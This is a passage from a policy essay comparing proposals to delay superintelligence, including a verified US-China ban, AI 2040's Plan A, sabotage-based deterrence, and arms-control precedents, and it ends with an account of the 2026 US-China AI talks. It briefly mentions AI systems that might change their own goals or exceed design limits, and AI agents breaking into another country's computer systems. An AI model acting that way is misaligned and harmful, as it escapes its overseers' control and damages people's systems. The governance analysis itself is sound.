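This design addresses nearly all seven conditions on paper. The main problem is the first condition, because governments would have to fear superintelligence enough to give up a great deal. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead, hurt markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

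The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, would let development continue more slowly. Its *AI 2040* sets out a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a decade spent on alignment and on spreading power widely. Even so, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

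Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. States might accept this more easily than a halt, since they would keep getting richer. But inspectors would have a harder job than under MIRI's draft, which lets them count operations, because Plan A requires them to distinguish AI research moving at an acceptable speed from research about to accelerate out of control. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, have criticised the plan because they reject the belief that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But someone who puts the risk at 10% could still want the delay.

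In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. Each state would expect its own bid to fail and so wouldn't make one. The attraction is that this needs no treaty and very little trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this position.

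Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND soon questioned the nuclear comparison. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack everybody can see. Under the sabotage plan, a state has to strike first, on uncertain evidence that a rival is approaching a threshold nobody has defined. It would have to look for hidden chips, much as treaty inspectors would, but without permission to enter the sites. A cyberattack might delay the project by only a few weeks and wouldn't destroy what the researchers had learned.

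The threat of sabotage could still support a treaty by giving its members a way to respond to a breach. A treaty would make sabotage less dangerous, because states would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a breach.

A joint international project would remove much of the reason to race, because every partner would share the result. Partners could also see each other's work from inside the project. But they would still need to look for secret national projects, and scientists who returned home could use what they had learned to help one.

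In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, which would have put it under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, while America wanted to keep them until controls were in place. A leader in AI might well face the same argument over when to give up its advantage. Scher and colleagues object for another reason, that an international body wouldn't know how to align superintelligence because nobody does.

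### Biological weapons and nuclear missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's depositary states, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

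The convention had a clear prohibition but failed on detection, since the Soviet Union cheated for well over a decade. It also failed on response. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The world survived this failure partly because the secret weapons didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over rivals that still had nuclear weapons. The United States had also given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it saw little military use for them. Few officials in Washington or Beijing think AI has little military use. A secret superintelligence programme might also need only a fraction of the time the Soviet Union had.

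Nuclear arms control did better once it included inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The later New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. These rivals didn't trust each other, so the treaties are good evidence that verification can partly replace trust.

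They also show how a treaty can fail after a violation is detected. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 treaty with a new missile. Five years of argument didn't bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Both sides could wait that long because a few extra missiles made little difference when each had thousands of warheads. New START's inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

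AI chips resemble missiles in that they are physical objects and few factories make the advanced ones. But a missile has one purpose and can't copy itself, whereas the same data centre may serve a hospital and train a forbidden model. The record of nuclear arms control therefore supports the chip controls in MIRI's draft agreement more than its ban on research.

### War, unchecked authority and a faster jump later

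Enforcing the agreement could start the war it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to be able to stop dangerous projects, but a nuclear-armed state might fight back. They could reply that a race also creates reasons for a preventive attack, without any agreed rules about when one is justified, and that control over chips would leave most hold-outs with little worth attacking. This reply works better for a small country that depends on imported chips than for China or the United States. If either of those two cheats, the other may have to resume racing or risk war.

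Others fear an authority that no one can check. A body that can inspect every large data centre and decide who may do research would have unusual power, and it could become a singleton if it also controlled the only advanced AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the current path creates more. In their design, the United States and China could each run their own checks, so neither would depend entirely on an international agency. But this protects other countries much less than it protects the two superpowers, which could use safety as a reason to keep every other country behind.

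If both members have to vote to renew the agreement every few years, either one can end it, which limits abuse but makes the agreement fragile. Requiring both to vote to end it makes the agreement more durable, but any abuse is also harder to stop. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, so someone would have to decide when that condition was met.

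A pause could also lead to a faster jump in AI capabilities once it ended. The world's AI computing capacity grew 4.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch measured. If chip production kept capacity growing at that rate through a two-year pause, developers would have 21 times as much computing power at the end. They could then skip several generations of models that would otherwise have shown warning signs. Better algorithms would make the jump larger, unless the agreement restricted them too.

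States could limit chip production during the pause, or even destroy some existing chips. They could also raise the limit in small steps, perhaps doubling it every six months as long as safety tests went well. Neither measure helps much if the agreement collapses suddenly and everyone starts racing. Plan A has an advantage over a complete halt in that case, because development continues and less unused potential builds up. Even a pause that ends badly may have been worthwhile if researchers learned enough about alignment in the meantime, but that depends on whether they can learn it from today's systems.

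### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments planned a second round of AI talks for November 2026. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that they had confirmed 27 November as the date. By 4 December, no report had emerged that the meeting had taken place or been postponed. The newspaper describes the original commitment as a meeting in the fourth quarter, which a December meeting would still satisfy.

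Even if the talks took place, they are far from an agreement to slow down. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to a dialogue. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) then announced the channel for reporting AI incidents.

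In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

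Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Biological Weapons Convention has roughly the same weakness, although it is a written agreement.

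The two governments are closest on the first condition, a shared view of the danger. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. Trump also says people have to be careful with the technology. But in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, which seems to rule out an agency like the one *Keep the Future Human* proposes.

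DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong also opposed limits on the pace of AI development, rejecting Amodei's and Altman's latest calls for caution. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development comes before everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, preferred civil aviation's model of safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. The experts did favour cooperation with the United States on safety.

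States may be able to agree on tests and reporting before they agree on pace. Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants the next US-China talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a first step toward a limit, though it would leave out models that companies keep for their own research. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

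Chip policy is making a later treaty harder to verify. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they may still buy with a licence because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks China is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track two chip industries instead of one, and the United States will no longer be able to offer chip access as an incentive. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
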